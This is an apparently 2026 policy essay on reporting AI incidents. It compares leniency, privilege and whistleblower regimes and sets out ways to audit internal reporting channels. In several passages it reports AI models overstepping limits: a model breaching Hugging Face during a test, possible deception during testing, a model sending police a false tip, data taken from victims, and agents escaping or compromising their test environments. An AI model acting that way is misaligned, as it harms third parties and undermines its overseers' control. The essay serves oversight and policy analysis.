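| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. But the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature and the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary that does not identify companies. SB 53 does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it, and neither the RAISE Act nor the AI Act appears to prevent such use. In the EU, the same office receives the reports and enforces the rules, an arrangement that made pilots distrust the FAA's first reporting programme.

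Congress has given more protection to companies that report cyberattacks against them. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure requires companies to report serious attacks within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred. It generally bars agencies from using the report to penalise the company and bars courts from admitting it as evidence. Agencies can still act on facts they learn elsewhere. These protections are harder to justify when the reporting company's own model carried out the attack.

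The new AI laws would have required companies to report little of what happened in 2026. SB 53 covers only what it defines as critical safety incidents. KQED concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face breach because nobody was killed or injured and the law excludes the kind of test involved. KQED overstates the exclusion, which covers only tests designed to provoke deception, so deception during this test might still have made the breach reportable. No federal law covers the incidents that SB 53 leaves out. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour that causes no data breach, consumer harm or loss to investors.

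Deadlines that run from discovery also give a company little reason to look for incidents. In July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip during testing. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. A 72-hour deadline would not have started until more than two months after the tip. A law could also require developers to review the records of risky tests within a fixed time.

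### The FAA's bargain with airlines

Since 1990 the FAA has offered aviation companies a version of the bargain it offers pilots. Under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, it will not fine a company that meets these conditions:

- The company reports the violation promptly, and generally before the FAA learns of it some other way.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It does not cast doubt on whether the company is qualified to operate.
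- The company stopped the violation as soon as it found it.
- The company agrees with the FAA on a lasting repair and later checks that it worked.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had flown 46 planes on almost 60,000 flights after missing mandatory inspections for cracks. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline accepted the disclosure but let the planes keep flying for about another week. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in several. Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, took the matter to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008. Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

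The programme had protected Southwest even though the airline was breaking one of its conditions, and this came to light only because whistleblowers inside the regulator exposed it. An AI regulator could guard against the same failure by having someone who does not deal with the company day to day confirm that a fault is fixed. It is harder to tell how many violations the programme has revealed, since nobody can count those that airlines never disclosed.

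### Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

Competition authorities have better evidence that leniency produces confessions. Under the US Justice Department's policy, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess and cooperate can escape prosecution, while the others risk heavy fines and prison for their executives. Each member therefore has a reason to confess first.

The US Justice Department began offering leniency to cartel members in 1978, but prosecutors kept wide discretion and received about one application a year. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for qualifying companies that came forward before an investigation began, and applications rose to about one a month. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) estimated from two decades of American cases that the new policy raised the rate at which the authorities detected cartels by about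 60% and reduced the rate at which companies formed them by about as much. These figures depend on a model, because nobody can observe undetected cartels.

Leniency lets some serious offenders escape punishment, including companies that profited from a cartel for years, but it does not cancel their customers' claims for compensation. Those claims may discourage companies from confessing, and some competition lawyers blame them for a fall in leniency applications in many countries since about 2015. In 2004 the US Congress limited the damages for companies that receive leniency and help the plaintiffs. Such a company pays for the harm its own sales caused, instead of triple damages for the whole cartel.

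An AI developer usually has no accomplice who might confess first, so the threat of exposure has to come from someone else who knows about the incident, such as a victim, an outside evaluator or an employee. Leniency for companies that report their own incidents therefore works better where employees can report safely.

### The privilege for hospital safety records

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the record of an incident instead of reducing the penalty. Hospitals can send reports and analyses of errors to independent patient safety organisations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. Courts generally can't order anyone to hand over this material, and plaintiffs can't use it as evidence. The privilege does not cover a patient's medical records or other original documents. A judge can also allow the reports and analyses to be used in a criminal case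 if they contain evidence of a crime, are material to the case and are not reasonably available elsewhere.

Patients' lawyers accuse hospitals of using the privilege to hide malpractice. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, the family of a woman who suffered severe brain damage asked for the hospital's reports of adverse incidents. The hospital argued they were privileged because it had put them in its patient safety system. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family, partly because state law already required the hospital to keep such reports. The ruling prevents a hospital from making a compulsory record secret by filing it in a protected system, but courts in other states have set different limits on the privilege.

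The evidence that the privilege has made hospitals more open is weak. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable, but that is the hospitals' own opinion. In 2025 the inspector general reported that hospitals had failed to capture about half of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients in October 2018, almost a decade after the privilege took effect.

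The useful part of the Act for AI is its distinction between analysis and original records. A law could keep a developer's postmortem out of court while leaving the logs and the model's transcripts available to victims. The victims in Anthropic's incident would need the transcripts to learn what Claude had taken, but they could prove their losses without Anthropic's analysis of which safeguards should have worked.

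### Who should receive the reports

Pilots trust NASA with their reports because it cannot punish them. Several proposals would give AI companies a similar body to report to. H.R. 9333, a bill in the House of Representatives, would create a voluntary programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for reporting AI flaws. NIST writes technical standards and does not fine developers. Like the federal whistleblower bills, the bill will lapse unless this Congress passes it.

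NIST already has a role through the voluntary guidance it published in October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. It also defines near misses and sets up channels for reporting both to the three agencies. These definitions are much broader than SB 53's and would cover a model that broke out of its test environment but did no damage.

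The guidance does not bind other authorities, so if a developer reports an incident to NIST, California can still demand the records and the EU can still open an investigation. Congress could bar federal and state agencies from using a report to NIST as evidence, as it did for reports of cyberattacks, but it could not bind the EU.

Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how they use the agreement. The agreement may help one developer warn another, but it gives victims and the public no role.

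A neutral recipient works best alongside a duty to report the most serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. It also says reporting systems may work better with safe harbours where companies do not already share the regulator's interest in disclosure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the EU's aviation regulation as proof that a duty to report is compatible with lenient treatment, and proposes something similar for the AI Act. But the aviation regulation is mainly designed to protect individual staff, so it is weaker evidence about how companies would respond. The duty also has to cover testing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reports mandatory only for deployed systems, which would miss incidents like those of 2026.

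### Conditions for leniency

A regulator could reduce or waive its own fine for a company that meets these conditions:

- The company reports before an outsider or an authority discovers the incident, and within days of finding it. It may correct an honest mistake in its first report without penalty.
- It warns anyone affected immediately, without waiting to finish its investigation.
- The violation was inadvertent. Leniency does not cover a deliberate breach, an altered record or a risk that senior managers knew about and concealed.
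- It preserves the logs and transcripts, and someone independent confirms that the fault is fixed.
- It has not had leniency for a similar fault in the previous five years.
- It has not retaliated against anyone who raised the problem.

Victims keep their right to compensation and to the original records they need to prove their losses. Prosecutors can still act on deliberate crimes.

If victims can still claim compensation from a company that reports its own incident, reporting costs the company more, so the penalty for concealment has to be high. Suppose a company finds that its model has damaged another firm's systems. It would owe the firm $4 million and the regulator a $10 million fine, but it thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone else will find out. Staying silent has an expected cost of $2.8 million (20% of $14 million). Reporting costs $4 million even if the regulator waives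 the whole fine, so a company that cares only about money will stay silent.

The regulator could change this by raising the fine for concealment above $16 million. Silence would then cost the company more than 20% of $20 million, or $4 million, on average. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is far too low for this. Protecting whistleblowers would also help. If it raised the chance of discovery to 50%, silence would cost $7 million on average at the original fine. The regulator could then impose a fine of almost $3 million on a company that confessed and still leave it better off than if it had stayed silent.

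The table applies some of the conditions to the two best-documented disclosures of 2026.

| Condition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three July incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Reported before anyone else discovered it | No, Hugging Face had already announced the breach | Apparently yes, for the two organisations it reached |
| Warned those affected promptly | No, Hugging Face told OpenAI | Within three days of finding the incidents, though the earliest dated from April |
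| Inadvertent | Disputed, since California alleges that OpenAI knowingly went without necessary safeguards | Anthropic blames a misconfiguration that neither it nor its testing partner knew about |
| Independent check | An outside review by METR | A review by METR, agreed by September |

An inadvertent failure may not deserve leniency if it happens again. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented. Now that every developer knows about the danger, a regulator could reasonably treat another unchecked connection as negligence.

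These conditions would also affect how managers treat their own staff. Suppose the security analyst tells his company that contractors can copy a model's weights. The company can still qualify for leniency if managers fix the fault and report it, but not if they ignore him and he goes to the regulator. The company's lawyers would then have a financial reason to want his report taken seriously.

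## Checking whether the system works

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An auditor can most easily ask how many reports a reporting system received, but that number can mean opposite things. A rise may mean that the company has become more dangerous or that its staff have come to trust the channel. If there are no reports, people may have nothing to report or may be afraid to speak up.

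### What a count of reports can hide

The count depends partly on what a company logs. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* covers 4,052 organisations that use its hotlines or case software. Their median in 2025 was 1.65 reports per 100 employees. The median was 2.36 among organisations that logged every report, including emails and conversations with managers, and 1.06 among those that logged only hotline and web reports. A company could therefore roughly double its count by logging emails and conversations too.

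The best evidence on what a high number of reports means is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller, which suggests that a high count is not a sign of more trouble. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version of the study. When a company's use of its system was one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how much companies differ), it had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

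The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and stay out of court, and the researchers found that companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less. The researchers could not read what people had written. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and only 8% concerned workplace safety. The study gives boards a good reason not to treat a high number of reports as bad news, but it provides little evidence about near misses with AI models.

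### Counting the failures that nobody reported

An auditor needs a count of failures that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, because the number of reports reflects both how often failures happen and how much staff trust the system. The US health department's inspector general used such a count to find that hospitals miss about half of harmful events. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) explains that an earlier review of 770 Medicare patients had identified 299 such events, and that the inspector general then asked the hospitals about 266 of them.

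TechTarget contrasts the result with the inspector general's 2012 report, in which hospitals had missed 86%. Some of the improvement may come from a change in method, because the earlier figure covered only incident reporting systems and the later one included other kinds of surveillance. Neither figure separates hospitals with a just culture programme from those without one, so neither shows whether such programmes work. A fair test would compare similar hospitals with and without a programme, using harm found in patients' records instead of the number of staff reports.

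An AI company can count its unreported failures more easily than a hospital can, because it can search its logs automatically. Suppose a company runs 20,000 tests a year in environments that should have no internet access. An auditor picks 5,000 at random, searches their logs for open connections, and checks how many of those connections someone had reported. In 2027 staff file 100 reports of open connections. The table shows three possible results for 2028.

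| | Reports | Failures in the 5,000 tests | Share of those that staff had reported | Estimated failures in all 20,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 25% | 400 |
| 2028, more trust | 200 | 100 | 50% | 400 |
| 2028, more danger | 200 | 200 | 25% | 800 |
| 2028, more danger and less trust | 100 | 200 | 12.5% | 800 |

Reports double in both the second and third rows. In the second, this is because staff have become twice as likely to report a failure, while the tests are as safe as before, so the board should be pleased. In the third, the company has twice as many failures and staff are no more willing to report them. The last row is the worst, but a board that looked only at the number of reports would see no change.

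A log search finds only failures that leave a trace, and it can miss some of those, as Anthropic's first search of its test records did. An auditor has to rely on other measures to find problems that logs don't record, such as a director telling a team to leave something out of a report.

### Six measures and how to compute them

| Measure | How to compute it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses per harmful event | Divide near-miss reports by events that caused harm | Managers can raise it by relabelling harmful events as near misses |
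| Share substantiated | Divide the reports that investigators confirmed by all the reports they closed | A high share may mean that only people with proof dare to report, and a low one may mean poor investigations |
| Time to feedback | Take the median number of days until the reporter learns what the company found or did, counting unanswered reports as still waiting | A quick reply may be empty |
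| Share of named reports | Divide reports that give a name by all reports | A company can raise it by discouraging anonymity |
| Reporters' careers | Compare reporters' pay, promotions and departures a year later with those of similar colleagues | With few reporters, a difference may be chance |
| Share of witnesses who report | In a staff survey, divide the people who reported a problem by the people who saw one | Frightened staff may not answer, or may not answer honestly |

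NAVEX gives benchmarks for some of these measures. In 2025 the median organisation substantiated 44% of its reports, and the median case took 28 days to close, up from 21 the year before. These figures come mostly from personnel complaints in industries such as retail and health care, so an AI company learns more by comparing itself with its own earlier years. A board should not tie managers' bonuses to any of the measures, because managers could improve most of them without making anyone safer.

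The most direct check for retaliation is to compare reporters' careers with those of similar colleagues who did not report. For each reporter, the auditor selects perhaps three colleagues who had the same kind of job, level, location and performance rating. The rating must predate the report, because a manager may retaliate through the next one. The comparison should cover equity as well as salary, and must include people who have left, or it will miss anyone the company dismissed.

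Suppose 3 of 30 reporters won promotion within a year (10%), compared with 18 of their 90 matched colleagues (20%). Even if reporters had the same 20% chance, three or fewer would be promoted about one time in eight. The gap justifies reading the 30 personnel files and combining several years of data, but it does not prove retaliation. The comparison also leaves out anonymous reporters, who may have had the most to fear. Someone who already knows the reporters' names should do the matching, so that the audit does not reveal their identities to anyone else.

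### Why surveys of retaliation disagree

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, regularly surveys employees about retaliation for reporting misconduct. In its *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 44% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 22% in 2013. Yet 69% of employees who saw misconduct reported it, the highest share the organisation had recorded. According to Jaeger, the worldwide share of employees who said they had experienced retaliation after reporting misconduct was 46% in both 2020 and 2023.

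These surveys measure employees' perceptions of retaliation, as the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2021) itself says. Companies' own investigators confirm far less, substantiating only 16% of retaliation reports in NAVEX's data. Neither source gives the true rate, because an employee may mistake a fair but harsh review for revenge, and an investigator may not want to accuse a manager who works for the same company.

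The wording of the question also matters. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16% of employees and about 40% of board members said they had faced retaliation for reporting or seen someone else face it. These figures can't be compared with the retaliation rate among people who reported, because several people may witness a single case. A company's own survey should ask separately whether people saw a safety problem, whether they reported it, and what happened to them afterwards.

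### What happens to retaliation complaints

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws. The table totals the outcomes OSHA published for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. It shows the aviation law separately because the proposed federal AI bill would use that law's complaint procedure.

| | All laws | Sarbanes-Oxley | Aviation |
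|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints resolved | 19,003 | 803 | 484 |
| Upheld | 203 (1%) | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) |
| Settled | 4,570 (24%) | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) |
| Dismissed | 10,808 (57%) | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) |

Employees withdrew the remaining complaints or took them to federal court.

A low win rate for employees does not show that most complaints are false. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every Sarbanes-Oxley complaint that the Labor Department decided in the law's first three years. OSHA ruled for the employee in only 13 of 361 cases. It rejected two-thirds of the cases on legal grounds, such as a missed 90-day deadline, without deciding whether the employer had retaliated. Employees won 10.7% of the cases in which OSHA considered why the employer had acted, and 55.6% of those in which the department's judges considered the same question on appeal, though few cases got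 that far. Moberly concluded that OSHA had tended to misapply the burden of proof.

Many complaints also failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Gitau and colleagues report that the department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, and that Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. Outside evaluators of AI models face a similar gap in protection today.

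Employers' lawyers explained the dismissals by telling the Center for Public Integrity (2010) that many complaints were weak or concerned ordinary workplace disputes. In one early case, an employee had complained about ventilation, not fraud. But OSHA also ruled against Amy Stroupe, a bank investigator who had uncovered a large property fraud, and a judge later found that the bank had retaliated against her.

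Settlements are hard to interpret because their terms are usually private and can range from a large payment to only a letter of recommendation. Case figures also omit everyone who never complained. So even if a company has never lost a case, an auditor can't conclude that it treats reporters well. The company should show the auditor its settlements, including any that restrict what the reporter may say.

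### What AI employees know about their own channels

The public evidence on AI companies is much thinner. *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI's 2025 appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, noted that no major AI company released data on how well its channels worked. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggested that many did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures". People who talk to a campaign group may be less happy than their colleagues, so the interviews cannot show how common these problems are.

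AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them, and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies, and respondents do not have to name their employer. The results may describe the industry, but a board will not be able to learn about its own staff from them. A board could have an outside body ask its staff the same questions and then publish the answers itself.

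Researchers at the University of Manchester (2026) interviewed engineers in technology, finance, chipmaking and research. The engineers readily recognised ethical risks in AI systems, but many lacked the authority or support to act on them. The study did not focus on frontier developers, but its findings suggest asking staff whether they expect a report to change anything, as well as whether they know where to send it.

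### Warning signs

A system can fail by letting managers punish reporters or by sheltering people who deserve punishment. Sheltering offenders may also undermine the system. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory study, tested whistleblowing channels at organisations that punish misconduct only mildly. It warns that such channels can make a company falsely appear to follow its rules.

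Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so an auditor should treat it as a reason to look further.

| Possible failure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters punished | A team stops reporting after a colleague who reported has left | The team fixed the fault | Independent interviews with the team and the person who left |
| Reporters punished | Named reports give way to anonymous ones | The company introduced an easier web form | Survey question on whether staff would give their names |
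| Reporters punished | Reporters lose duties, access or bonuses | Their performance was poor | Matched comparison, and records from before the report |
| Reporters punished | Almost nobody reports | Little has gone wrong | Log search and a test report |
| Offenders sheltered | One person appears in several protected reports | They work on the riskiest system | Search of closed cases by person and by system |
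| Offenders sheltered | Confessions arrive just after an investigation starts | The investigation reminded people to report | Comparison of each confession's date with the first alert or question |
| Offenders sheltered | Senior staff rarely face discipline | They do less hands-on work | Second review of closed cases, without names |
| Offenders sheltered | A fault returns after the company closed the case | It has a new cause | Fresh test of the repair |

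JD Supra's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* recommends checking for retaliation by monitoring three to five pieces of data for 90 days after a case closes. Most annual reviews would fall outside that 90-day period.

### Test reports and reviews of closed cases

Test reports can reveal basic faults. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes sent four invented inquiries about misconduct to nearly 250 companies. He ran into an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email, at one-fifth of them, and about 10% did not respond in time. In a 2018 draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, he wrote that 13% openly discouraged anonymous reports.

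An auditor could do the same at an AI company with the board's permission. The auditor would use a personal device to report an invented fault in a test environment created for the purpose, then record how long the reply took, who read the report, and whether the supposed reporter's name reached anyone who should not have it. The report must not accuse a real person, and one senior engineer should know in advance so that it doesn't cause an unnecessary shutdown.

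A company can reply promptly to a report and still not investigate it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who found that more than seven hotline calls over two years had pointed to the same theft scheme. The scheme cost the company over $100,000, and the manager thought following up the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. An auditor can find such failures by grouping closed cases by person and system instead of reading them one at a time.

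The auditor should also have a second panel decide a sample of closed cases again. The sample should include every case that involved a senior manager or alleged retaliation, and a random selection of the rest. The second panel should not see names, job titles or the original decision. Some disagreement is normal, since participants in Lorenzo and colleagues' study matched the researchers' classifications less than half the time. The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. For example, if the second panel is harsher in 11 of 12 disagreements about senior staff, but disagreements about junior staff go equally often in each direction, the first panel has probably been protecting senior staff. The board should then give future cases about senior staff to someone else.
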